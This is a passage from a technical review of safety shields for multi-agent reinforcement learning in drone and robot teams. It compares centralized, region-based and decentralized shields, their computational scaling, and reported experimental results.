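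Bharadwaj and colleagues applied cost-based shields to mission planning for drones in a warehouse. Most other work on shielding teams is less directly about drones. They tested the shielded team only in simulation, using the physics simulator Gazebo and the robot software ROS.

### What separate shields would lose

The best argument for a centralized shield is that it can allow every joint action that is safe in the model. If the two robots in the corridor had separate shields, each allowing only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, blue could only move left and orange could only move right. Only one of the six safe joint actions would remain, and neither robot could stay where it is.

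Separate cautious shields can block the team's best action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two robots each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. The team earns the most reward from (1, 0). A centralized shield allows this choice, while separate cautious shields allow only (0, 0). For n drones outside a doorway that admits one at a time, a centralized shield allows n + 1 joint actions, while separate cautious shields allow only the one in which every drone waits.

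Adalat and colleagues found that cautious shields do not exist for the chosen rules in three of their six benchmarks. In one, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third goes through, and the third must always have a way back. A shield for the third robot alone must assume that the others may walk away. For their comparison, they had to use a stricter rule that keeps the third robot out of the doorways. A centralized shield could let it through and keep the other two on their plates.

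Adalat and colleagues use a learner with centralized control and a centralized shield as their upper baseline for reward. Designers of local shields can use the same baseline to measure how much performance is lost with local shields. The benchmarks simulate trains, cars, warehouse robots and grid puzzles, but the doorway problem would be the same for drones.

### How the game grows

The number of combinations limits centralized shields to very small teams. On a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, one robot has 25 states and 125 pairs of a state and an action. Each further robot multiplies the number of pairs by 125:

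| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 625 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 125 | About 2 million |
| 4 | 390,625 | 625 | About 244 million |
| 6 | About 244 million | 15,625 | About 3.8 trillion |

A program that checked ten million pairs a second would need 24 seconds to check every pair once in the game for four robots, and more than four days for six. Recording whether each joint action is allowed, at one bit per pair, would take about 31 megabytes for four robots and 477 gigabytes for six. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, name long computation and huge databases as obstacles to computing shields in advance for large environments.

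Drones reach the limit sooner. With 1,000 cells of airspace and seven actions (hovering and moving in six directions), two drones have 49 million joint state-action pairs and three have 343 billion. These counts track only position. If the model also includes velocity and has a million states per drone, two drones have a trillion joint states, not counting actions.

Several techniques make the game smaller:

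- **Relative positions.** Two robots on the 5 × 5 grid have 625 joint positions but only 81 different offsets from each other, almost eight times fewer. The saving shrinks as the team grows. For four robots, the number of arrangements falls from 390,625 to 136,161, and for six robots it does not even halve. The model also loses the positions of walls and fences, as in the corridor.
- **Symmetry.** If the robots are identical and follow the same rules, it does not matter which robot is where. This reduces the 244 million pairs for four robots to about 10.7 million, and the 3.8 trillion for six to about 6 billion. A seventh robot would still multiply the number by almost 19. Robots with different weights or different rules are not interchangeable, so a cost function can cancel the saving.
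- **Solving individual rules first.** An action that breaks a robot's own geofence is unsafe whatever its teammates do. The designer can remove such actions with one small game per robot before building the joint game.
- **Symbolic solvers.** These programs represent large sets of states by compact formulas or diagrams instead of listing every state. They work well when the sets have a regular structure, but in the worst case the representation grows as fast as the list. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used the symbolic solver Slugs and still could not compute a centralized shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

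A faster computer helps little, since one 125 times as fast can handle only one more robot on this grid. A smaller neural network does not help, because the shield's size does not depend on the policy. Learning has a similar problem if one learner estimates a separate value for every joint action. Ten robots with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this figure to explain why the method is rarely practical.

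Könighofer suggests leaving out opponents that are too far away to matter and looking only a limited number of steps ahead. Her example is a shield for Pac-Man, where the opponents are ghosts. For a drone team, the first idea would mean splitting the single game into several smaller ones, because drones at opposite ends of a site rarely need to coordinate.

### One place that must know and command everything

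A centralized shield must receive the current state and proposed action of every robot, check the actions and return its decision before any robot moves. The usual definition treats this exchange as instantaneous. If messages take 0.1 seconds each way, a drone flying at 5 m/s travels a metre before the shield's answer arrives. The designer has to include this movement in the model or widen the separation distance. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) criticize earlier enforcement methods for also requiring every robot to know the state of every other robot.

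All the robots must also obey their commands at the same moment. When the shield allows (left, left) in the corridor, orange moves into the cell that blue is leaving. If blue's motor fails or its command gets lost, orange runs into it, even though the shield's decision was correct. An aircraft outside the team obeys no commands, so the model has to treat it as part of the environment. A designer who doubts that a particular team member will obey can treat it the same way, though this makes the shield more cautious.

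The computer that runs the shield is a single point of failure. If it crashes or an attacker jams its radio link, the drones receive no approved commands. If they then follow their learned policies, they fly unprotected, with nothing coordinating the team. Braking and hovering is a natural fallback, but it can cause a collision that the shield would have prevented.

Suppose two drones fly at 5 m/s at the same height on paths that cross at a right angle, and each is 3.125 m from the crossing. If one accelerates at 4 m/s² and the other brakes at 4 m/s², they pass about 1 metre apart, so a centralized shield with a minimum separation of half a metre could allow this situation. But if the shield fails when both drones are 3.125 m from the crossing and both brake at 4 m/s², they both stop at the crossing.

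To prevent this, the designer can let the environment disable the shield as one of its moves in the game, after which every drone follows its fixed fallback. The winning region then contains only states from which the fallback is also safe. This makes the shield more cautious during normal flight, because it can no longer rely on one drone speeding up while another brakes. The fallback must also end in a landing, since drones cannot hover forever, and each drone needs its own place to land.

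A standby computer can take over if the first fails, but to enforce a rule with a time limit, it needs the state of the safety automaton as well as the drones' current positions. That state records, for example, how many steps each drone has already spent in a restricted zone. The standby computer therefore has to follow the run from the start or assume the worst about everything it missed.

The same advantages and risks arise in city air traffic. According to *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility* (2024), centralized control can find globally optimal routes, while decentralized control is more resilient when a single component fails. Suda Bharadwaj, who worked on both the centralized shield and the minimum-cost shields, also proposed a decentralized design for such traffic. In this design, as described in *Urban Air Mobility* (2025), each "vertihub" manages the airspace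 around it, "vertiports" oversee the vehicles, and contracts between these components keep the whole system safe.

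## Separate shields for separate regions of space

Besides the centralized shield, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues propose factored shields, which replace the joint game with several smaller ones. Each factored shield covers one region of space and whichever robots are in it.

### Crossing a border

The designer divides the space into regions and decides how many robots each shield must be able to handle at once. For each region, a program solves a safety game that contains only that region's cells. The game does not specify which robots are present, so the shield remains valid as robots come and go. Besides the usual moves, robots have two actions, "join" and "leave", which represent crossing the region's border.

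During operation, every step has three phases:

1. The program assigns each robot to the shield of its region. If a robot's action would take it across a border, the program also assigns it to the neighbouring shield, and turns the action into a request to leave one region and a request to join the other.
2. Each shield checks the actions of its robots and replaces unsafe ones with a safe default, such as "stay".
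3. A robot crosses the border only if both shields accept its requests. Otherwise it stays where it is and receives a penalty.

Suppose one shield guards cells 1 to 3 of the six-cell corridor from the centralized example, and another guards cells 4 to 6. Blue stays in cell 3 while orange tries to move left from cell 4. The right-hand shield accepts orange's request to leave. The left-hand shield refuses the request to join, because both robots would end up in cell 3, so orange stays in cell 4.

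In the next step, blue moves left to cell 2 and orange tries again. The left-hand shield controls blue's move, so cell 3 is certain to be free, and both shields accept. Orange moves into cell 3, and the left-hand shield guards orange from then on.

A green robot in cell 5 may also be trying to follow orange. When orange requests to leave, the right-hand shield has no information about whether the left-hand shield will accept, so it must keep green out of cell 4 until orange has gone. If a line of robots moves left through the corridor, only one can cross the border every two steps, whereas a centralized shield could let the whole line advance in every step.

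### Why the regions are safe together

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove safety case by case. If no robot crosses a border, each shield keeps its own region safe, so the whole space is safe. If a robot crosses after both shields have accepted, neither region becomes unsafe. If the new region's shield refuses, the robot stays in its old region, which remains safe because that region's shield allowed for a refusal.

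Allowing for refusals also prevents robots from swapping places across a border. If blue and orange try to swap, each shield must allow for the possibility that its own robot might be unable to leave, so it refuses the incoming robot.

The proof does not address the case where the shield ahead accepts a robot but the shield behind holds it back. This is harmless for collision avoidance, since a robot that fails to arrive only leaves a cell free. It could matter for a rule that needs the robot to arrive, for instance to hold a door open.

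The safety rule must also split into one rule per region. Collision avoidance on a grid can be split this way, but a limit on the total number of drones in the air cannot, unless the designer gives each region a fixed share. Time limits need care when a drone must enter another region to meet them. Suppose a drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps, and the only exit leads into another region. That region's shield could block the drone until the time runs out, so a correct shield for the zone's own region would never let the drone into the zone. The designer can avoid this by putting the zone and its exit in the same region.

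Factored shields, like a centralized shield, require instantaneous communication at every step. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) consider this unrealistic in many environments.

### The 2021 experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on four grid maps with two robots each. A robot received −1 for a valid move, −10 for hitting a wall, −30 for hitting the other robot and 100 for reaching its target. Each factored shield covered a block of 3 × 3 cells.

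The shielded robots used CQ-learning, in which a robot takes the other into account only where it has detected a conflict. The comparison also included independent Q-learning, in which each robot learns without information about the other. Each table entry lists the number of steps, the reward and the number of collisions, averaged over ten runs. Each run had 1,000 training episodes followed by ten evaluation episodes.

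| Map | Fewest possible steps | CQ, factored shields | CQ, centralized shield | CQ, no shield | Independent, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 7.31, 93.74, 0 | 7.03, 93.85, 0 | 8.66, 89.53, 0.40 | 30.35, −10.20, 20.30 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 13.20, 84.88, 0 | 12.08, 88.44, 0 | 10.96, 88.96, 0.20 | 46.58, −19.17, 11.60 |
| MIT | 18 | 29.96, 37.96, 0 | 28.38, 73.94, 0 | 42.93, 30.38, 0.90 | 20.84, 77.33, 0 |
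| SUNY | 10 | 14.02, 83.77, 0 | 11.97, 88.44, 0 | 13.97, 84.78, 0.30 | 34.80, −160.18, 72.60 |

Both kinds of shield prevented every collision during both training and evaluation. The robots took 0.3 to 2 more steps with factored shields than with a centralized one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute the difference to delays when robots switch shields.

On the MIT map, the reward was 37.96 with factored shields and 73.94 with the centralized shield. Delays account for less than two points of this gap, since the difference was 1.6 steps and the reward per move is −1. Other penalties, perhaps for hitting walls, probably account for most of it. Independent Q-learning without a shield had no collisions on this map and earned the highest reward, although it did very badly on the other three maps.

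Raising the penalty for collisions did not make independent Q-learning reliably safe. The robots took longer to reach their targets, and on the MIT and SUNY maps they learned policies that did not pursue them. CQ-learning had far fewer collisions even with a fairly low penalty, but it also could not guarantee zero collisions.

A second set of tests used four simulated particles that could only occupy points on a grid spaced 0.1 units apart. They learned with MADDPG, a neural-network method in which each agent also learns to model the others' policies. Each shield covered a 5 × 5 block of grid points. Without shields, the particles collided about 207 times over 20,000 training episodes in the "cross" task and about 14,419 times in the "antipodal" task. With factored shields, they never collided in either task. Rewards in the cross task were about the same with and without shields, but in the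 antipodal task the unshielded particles received higher rewards.

The program computed every shield in these experiments within two minutes. It could not compute a centralized shield for more than two robots on the grid maps. The tests with four particles therefore compare factored shields only with no shield, so they do not show how much the borders reduce reward.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) provides some evidence of this drawback from grid maps with four robots each. Factored shields again prevented all collisions, but robots got stuck at the borders between regions and needed more steps than with shields that merge when robots come close to each other.

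### Crowding and the cost of computation

The computation needed for factored shields depends on how many robots can be in one region, not on the size of the fleet. In a 3 × 3 block, a robot is either in one of nine cells or outside, and it has five moves plus "join" and "leave". This gives 10 × 7 = 70 state-action pairs for one robot and 70ᵏ for k robots. A drone in a 3 × 3 × 3 block has 27 cells and seven moves, which gives 28 × 9 = 252 pairs for one drone and 252ᵏ for k drones. Robots asking to enter count towards k.

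| Robots per region | Pairs in a 3 × 3 block | Pairs in a 3 × 3 × 3 block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 252 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 63,504 |
| 3 | 343,000 | 16 million |
| 4 | 24 million | 4 billion |
| 6 | 118 billion | 256 trillion |

Suppose 12 robots share a 9 × 9 map divided into nine blocks. If each shield handles at most three robots, the nine games have about 3 million pairs in total, while the joint game has about 2 × 10³¹. But if six robots may gather in one block, that block's game has 118 billion pairs, and checking each once takes more than three hours at ten million pairs a second.

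Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) argue in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factored shields scale significantly better only if very few robots ever interact. The 2021 experiments used at most four robots, so they cannot settle the question.

A designer can keep the computation small by limiting the number of robots in each region. When a region is full, other robots have to wait to enter. This may be acceptable for delivery drones that rarely meet, but it is much less suitable for a team that has to work close together.

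On a larger scale, Bharadwaj, Carr and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control Synthesis for Air Traffic Management in Urban Air Mobility*, limit how many aircraft each vertihub may admit to its sector of a city's airspace. They tested the design on simulated traffic between 1,000 take-off and landing sites.

Computing a vertihub's controller took 23 seconds with three landing sites in the sector, 21 minutes with four and almost four hours with five, but the time did not depend on the number of aircraft. These controllers count aircraft and track delays instead of following each aircraft's position, which a shield would have to do to prevent individual collisions.

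### Borders for vehicles that cannot stop at once

On a grid, a robot can stay in its cell when a shield refuses its request, but a flying drone can't stop instantly. In one simulation by Xiao and colleagues, the robots have momentum, so "stay" means keeping the current velocity, and the researchers added a separate "brake" action. A drone must likewise brake by default at a border, and it must send its request while it still has room to stop.

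If the reply takes one decision period of 0.5 seconds, the drone from the earlier examples must send its request at least 5.625 m before the border when it flies at 5 m/s. Every point in a region 10 m wide is within that distance of a border. At 2 m/s, 1.5 m is enough, so a speed limit near borders allows smaller regions.

The region ahead also needs free space, because a drone that enters at 5 m/s can't stop just past the border. Once the drone is too close to stop before the border, that region's shield can no longer withdraw its acceptance and has to keep the space free until the drone arrives.

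Two drones on opposite sides of a border can be dangerously close even though each is inside its own region, and neither region's shield covers both. *Hierarchical Large Scale Multirobot Path (Re)Planning* (Pan, Hsu and Ayanian, 2024) solves this in a path planner for quadrotors by adding a buffer along each border. The buffer's width depends on the minimum distance allowed between drones, which accounts for downwash, the air that a drone pushes down onto anything below it. Inside the buffer, the planner keeps only crossing points that it has checked for conflicts with the other region.

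Drones need three-dimensional regions because they fly vertically and produce downwash, so each region has borders above and below as well as on the sides. In small blocks, most cells lie on the border: 26 of 27 in a 3 × 3 × 3 block and 98 of 125 in a 5 × 5 × 5 block. Larger regions have proportionally fewer border cells, but they can also hold more drones, which makes each game harder to solve.

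Waiting at a border uses up a drone's battery. In the air-traffic design, aircraft circle where two sectors overlap until they are allowed into the next one, and the controllers guarantee an upper limit on the delay. Pan and colleagues consider hovering until a crossing is clear unsuitable for drones. Their planner uses one-way crossing points and lets drones cross without stopping. They demonstrated it with up to 142 simulated drones and with 32 real Crazyflies.

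The flights are good evidence that small drones can share a space divided into regions. However, the planner computed collision-free paths rather than correcting a learned policy, so the flights do not show how often shields would reject such a policy's actions at the borders.

Xiao and colleagues also found that factored shields fail in an unbounded space, because a designer can't compute shields for all of it in advance. A keep-in geofence avoids this problem for drones that stay on one site.

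### Choosing regions and recognising poor ones

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided their maps by hand, using what they knew about each problem. Pan and colleagues automated the division. Their program groups a network of possible waypoints into parts of similar size, then separates the parts with flat planes so that every region is convex. A drone flying straight between two points in a convex region therefore stays out of neighbouring regions.

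A high-level planner then chooses each drone's sequence of regions. It limits how many drones enter each region and sends some on detours of limited length. *Scalable Multi-robot Motion Planning via Hierarchical Subproblem Expansion and Workspace Decomposition Refinement* (2026) also gives each region a capacity and plans routes from region to region. Such planning makes conflicts less likely but does not rule them out, so a team of learning robots that uses it would still need shields.

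Queues at a border suggest that it cuts across a busy route or that the region behind it is too small. In the simulations by Bharadwaj and colleagues, sectors with few overlaps had few bottlenecks, mostly where aircraft entered or left. When the overlaps were close together, aircraft in one sector had to wait for the next sector to clear, and the delays spread from sector to sector. The effect of adding sectors depends on the layout. In a layout with many overlaps, doubling the number of sectors reduced the average waiting time by only about 3%.

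A poor division can also cause deadlock, in which drones block each other permanently. Suppose two neighbouring regions each hold at most two drones, both are full, and one drone in each needs to cross into the other. Because the drone leaving a region may fail to get out, each region's shield keeps the incoming drone out, even if the two drones have plenty of room to pass each other. Both drones stay stuck without breaking any safety rule. Allowing at most three drones in the two regions together prevents this deadlock, because one place is always free.

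If a border between regions runs across the middle of a narrow passage, two drones can enter from opposite ends and meet there. The designer can prevent this by making the whole passage one region with a limit of one drone. *Ensuring Progress for Multiple Mobile Robots via Space Partitioning* (2021) presents a division of space designed to prevent deadlock in narrow passages, so that robots can always reach every point safely in finite time.

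Unnecessarily long routes are harder to notice. Each refusal brings a penalty during training, so a policy may learn to avoid a busy border altogether. If drones still take the detour when they fly alone, the cause is probably training rather than current traffic.

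## Splitting a central shield into one shield per robot

Centralized and factored shields need messages at every step. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues removed this need by computing a centralized shield in advance and splitting it into one shield per robot. During operation, each robot checks only its own action, without knowing what the others have chosen. The individual shields are safe in combination, and together they are called a decentralized shield.

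### What each robot must manage alone

Each robot's shield gives it a list of allowed actions. The robots choose independently, so any combination of actions from their lists can occur, and every combination must be safe. Melcer and colleagues call a shield Cartesian if its allowed joint actions are exactly the combinations of such lists. Some rules are hard to split this way. For example, if an even number of robots must choose a certain action, no robot can tell whether its own choice is safe without knowing what all the others chose.

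The shield must also be unambiguous, meaning that each robot can work out the shield's next state from what it observes. Suppose several robots each control a water valve and can see the flow from every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. If no water flows from a valve, it may be closed, or it may be open and dry by chance. If the shield counts how long each valve has been open, the other robots can't determine its state. The condition is easier to meet for collision avoidance on a grid, because the robots' positions can determine the shield's state.

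The 2022 method assumes that all robots derive the same safety information, such as their relative positions, from their observations. The robots therefore don't need to tell each other their actions, but real drones might still have to broadcast their positions. Every robot must also obey its own shield, because the other robots' lists depend on it doing so.

### Building the lists

Searching directly for a decentralized shield is hard, and closely related problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Melcer and colleagues therefore start from a centralized shield, without which no decentralized shield can exist. Any centralized shield can be split crudely by prescribing a single safe joint action in every situation, but this leaves the policies nothing to choose.

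The algorithm starts from such a joint action and adds as much freedom as it can. For each shield state and each observation possible there, it works as follows:

1. Pick any joint action that the centralized shield allows, and put each robot's part of it on that robot's list.
2. Take an action that is not yet on some robot's list, and combine it with every combination of actions on the other robots' lists.
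3. Add the action if all the resulting joint actions are safe and each possible next observation still identifies a single next shield state. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other action of every robot.

Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that each have three actions, here called a, b and c. The algorithm starts from (a, a), where both robots take action a. It adds b to robot 1's list and rejects c, which could be unsafe. For robot 2, it rejects b because the robots could no longer tell which state the shield was in. It then adds c. Robot 1 can then choose a or b, and robot 2 can choose a or c. The algorithm never has to check (c, c), because c is not on robot 1's list.

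Two more steps turn the lists into one automaton per robot. The split shields are safe because they allow only combinations of actions that the centralized shield already allowed, and because all the robots agree on that shield's current state.

### Right of way

In the earlier example by Adalat and colleagues, two robots each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. A Cartesian set that contained both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would need 1 on both lists, so it would also contain (1, 1). Every split therefore loses at least one of the three safe joint actions. The two best splits each lose exactly one:

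| Right of way | Robot 1's list | Robot 2's list | Lost joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Robot 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 0) |

If the algorithm starts from (0, 0), the robot it processes first gets right of way. If it starts from (1, 0), robot 1 gets right of way regardless of the order. The algorithm does not use rewards, so it may well rule out the joint action with the highest team reward. Promises between robots can recover such actions.

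A robot with right of way must always leave every other robot at least one safe action. Within that limit, the other robots must allow for anything it might do.

The starting action can also affect how many joint actions remain. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4 of the six-cell corridor, six of the nine joint actions are safe. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm lets blue move left or stay, and orange stay or move right, which keeps four of the six. Starting from (left, left), it forces blue to move left and lets orange take any action, which keeps only three.

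A split rules out more safe joint actions as more robots compete for the same place. With ten drones outside a doorway that admits one at a time, it allows only two of the 11 safe joint actions, because only one drone's shield can allow it to enter. If that drone's policy keeps choosing to wait, the others can never go through. The algorithm can consider the robots in a different order in each state, but this doesn't help while the state stays the same. A designer could add a step counter to the shield's state and use it to rotate the right of way, but this makes the shield larger.

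### Two robots on four maps

Melcer and colleagues tested the split on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used, again with two robots. They used one shield, based on the robots' relative positions, for all four maps. On a laptop, computing the centralized shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

On average, the centralized shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the decentralized one allowed 22.07, about 5% fewer. The loss occurs mostly when the robots are close together. For example, two robots in neighbouring cells of an open grid have 22 safe joint actions, and no split can keep more than 16 of them.

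Each robot learned independently for 2.5 million steps. The table gives the average return over ten training runs and, for unshielded robots, the number of collisions in 100 test episodes. Robots with either kind of shield never collided.

| Start | Map | Centralized shield | Decentralized shield | No shield | Collisions without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
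| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0 |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| Random | MIT | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently performs better. On the Pentagon map, however, the decentralized shield reduced the return by 7 points with fixed starts and 8 with random starts. The standard errors were large (5.8 and 3.5 points), so the training runs must have differed widely.

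Melcer, Amato and Tripakis repeated the experiment with 50 training runs in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). They discounted later rewards this time, so the returns are lower. On the Pentagon map, the gap between the two shields almost vanished for fixed starts (31.1 with the decentralized shield and 31.9 with the centralized one) but remained for random starts (32.4 and 39.6). On the SUNY map, the gap disappeared. Splitting may therefore reduce performance on some maps, but the remaining Pentagon gap is only about twice its standard error.

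The 2022 tests also overstated how often unshielded robots collide, because the robots still made 5% of their choices at random. Without these random choices, unshielded robots on the ISR map with fixed starts had 4.0 collisions per 100 episodes instead of 12.3.

### Robots with momentum

A second experiment in 2022 was closer to flight because the robots could not stop instantly. Two simulated particles moved on a grid, and each action changed a particle's velocity instead of moving it directly. Their relative speed could not exceed 2 units per step along each axis. They had to avoid colliding and stay within 10 units of each other along each axis. The centralized shield allowed 21.67 joint actions on average, and the decentralized one allowed 20.81.

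Both shields received only relative positions and inferred the velocity from how the positions changed. When the policies could also observe velocity, the two shields led to the same returns, 91.6 from fixed starts and 94.6 from random ones. Policies that observed only positions committed 115.7 violations in 100 episodes from random starts without a shield, and none with either shield.

These position-only policies earned more with the decentralized shield than with the centralized one, 80.5 compared with 70.8 from random starts. Melcer and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that a centralized shield can confuse a robot that learns alone, because it may block an action at one moment and allow it at another depending on what another robot did. A decentralized shield depends only on what the robot itself observes. But in the 2024 repeat, the centralized shield did slightly better, by less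 than the margin of error, so the decentralized shield's earlier advantage may have been chance.

### The central shield has to exist first

The time needed to split a centralized shield is proportional to the number of pairs of a shield state and an observation. This number can get large because the size of a centralized shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of robots. Before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable states, the shield for two robots on the grid maps had 71,130 states, and the one for the two particles had 170,348.

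In the earlier example of a 5 × 5 grid, each extra robot multiplied the size of the joint game by 125. If computation time grew at the same rate, a third robot would increase the synthesis time from five minutes to about ten hours, and the splitting time from 30 seconds to about an hour. A fourth would increase the synthesis time to almost two months. The experiments with two robots provide little evidence about larger drone teams.

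Splitting the shield reduces the memory needed on board each robot. For four robots on the 5 × 5 grid, one robot's table needs five bits per joint position, or about 244 kilobytes, compared with 31 megabytes for the table of joint actions.

An error in the central model carries over to every robot's shield. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. These models covered only two robots on a grid. A model of several drones that includes wind and braking distances is much easier to get wrong.

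Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both the hand-built model and the centralized shield. For each robot i, a neural network gives every action aᵢ in state s a safety score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the robot may take actions that score above 0.5. During training, the networks learn a joint score:

F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ))

Here D is another learned function. The joint score can't be lower than the lowest individual score. So if the networks correctly give an unsafe joint action a score near 0, at least one robot's own score must also be near 0, and that robot's shield blocks its action. The scores are scaled so that each robot's best action always gets 1, so every robot has at least one allowed action.

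In a grid world and a simulated kitchen, two robots with learned shields eventually stopped colliding, but they had to collide during training to learn what was unsafe. The method also needs full observation and a safe joint action in every state. A drone flying too fast towards a wall has no safe action, so the method doesn't yet suit drones.

### Robots that see different things

A drone may see only nearby teammates, and two drones may see different parts of the site. Melcer and colleagues extended the split to such cases in 2024. The designer specifies what each robot might observe in every state of the model, and the program splits the centralized shield separately for each state. If a robot can't tell several states apart, its shield permits only the actions that the split allows it in all of them.

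Splitting a central shield can leave a robot with no allowed action. Suppose two robots each choose 0 or 1. In state A they must make the same choice, and in state B they must make opposite choices. Only robot 1 can tell the states apart. If the split requires robot 1 always to choose 0, robot 2 must choose 0 in state A and 1 in state B, which it can't do because it can't tell which state it is in. The split works if it instead requires robot 2 always to choose 0, because robot 1 can choose 0 in state A and 1 in state B.

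Trying every combination of splits would take far too long, so Melcer and colleagues translate the problem into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The formula has three kinds of conditions:

- The solver chooses one split for each state.
- If a robot's action is not allowed in the chosen split for a state, the robot may not take it after any observation it could make in that state.
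- Each robot has at least one allowed action after every possible observation.

If the solver finds a solution, the shields are safe. If it doesn't, a shield that uses more past observations may still exist. The program can include a fixed number of earlier observations, which is enough to determine the particles' velocity.

How far a robot must see depends on how quickly another could reach it. On the four grid maps, robots that saw each other only within two cells could still have safe shields, because robots further apart can't collide in one step. Drones need much more range. If two drones fly towards each other at 5 m/s and decide every half second, each needs 5.625 m to coast for one period and then brake. A shield can therefore let a drone that sees nobody coast at that speed only if the drones can see each other from at least 11.25 m away, plus the minimum separation.

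### Flashlights and memory

The hardest test in the 2024 paper used two robots that could see only adjacent cells and had to move in every step. Each had a flashlight that extended its view to five cells for one step and then had to recharge. Only the SAT method produced decentralized shields for this task. The table gives average returns over ten training runs from random starts:

| Grid | Steps to recharge | Decentralized, no memory | Decentralized, one earlier observation | Centralized shield | No shield | Violations per 100 episodes without shield |
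|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 6.4 |

The shielded robots had no violations, but when they could rarely see each other, their shields left them too little freedom to do the task well. More memory helped. With two earlier observations in memory, the return on the 6 × 6 grid with six recharge steps rose from 30.0 to 62.9. However, the split then took 273 seconds instead of 3, and the formula had almost 26 million variables for a model with only 2,400 states. These times don't include computing the centralized shield.

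### Following a protocol from memory

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) let each robot's shield remember more than a fixed number of observations. The designer writes a protocol that specifies which states the team may enter next and can include branches and loops. A program combines the protocol with the model and chooses the largest Cartesian set of safe joint actions at each stage. Each robot then tracks all the situations that fit its observations so far, and its shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

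The simplest example has two blind robots on a small grid. A shield without memory would have to give a blind robot the same list of allowed actions at every step, and no fixed lists are both safe and useful on this grid. With a protocol, each robot can count steps and follow a timetable that takes both robots to their targets. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, confirmed that the robots could not collide and would always have an allowed action.

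Yang and Yoshida also tested two general protocols with two or three robots that moved at random on grids with obstacles. A cautious protocol prevented all collisions, but all the robots reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs. A more permissive one also prevented all collisions and usually did much better, but it sometimes failed to offer a robot any safe action:

| Robots | Grid | Range of view in cells | Runs in which the shield failed | Runs in which all reached their targets |
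|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 4 × 4 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 36.3% | 29.2% |

Without a shield, collisions occurred on the 4 × 4 grid in 72.7% of runs with two robots and 96.9% of runs with three. The permissive protocol also prevented every collision, without failing, when two robots used trained policies on a 3 × 3 grid.

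The safety rule in these tests forbids two robots from ending a step in the same cell but lets them swap cells, so a designer would have to strengthen it for drones. With three robots that could see only one cell ahead, the shield failed in more than a third of runs. Such failures matter more in the air than on a grid, because braking or landing may not be safe either.

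## Building each robot's shield from promises the others keep

Splitting a centralized shield requires computing it first. Brorholt and colleagues skip this step and use assume-guarantee synthesis to compute a small shield for each robot directly. Each robot's promise is a safety rule that its own shield enforces and that the other robots' shields may assume holds. A contract is a set of promises, one per robot, that together imply the team's safety rule.

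### A car that cannot stay safe alone

The main example of Brorholt and colleagues is a platoon, a line of cars that follow each other. They number the cars from back to front. The front car is part of the environment, and every other car has its own controller. Once a second, each controller either brakes or accelerates at 2 m/s², or coasts. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so the cars can reverse. The team must keep every gap between neighbouring cars above 0 and below 200 metres. Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

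If this rule is divided so that each car is responsible for the gap in front of it, the last car can maintain its gap alone, but a car in the middle can't, because the car behind may run into it. In the model, cars that crash stop and no longer obey commands. The middle car then can't move away if the car in front reverses, so no local shield can guarantee its gap. Letting the middle car observe the gap behind it doesn't help, because it can't control the car there.

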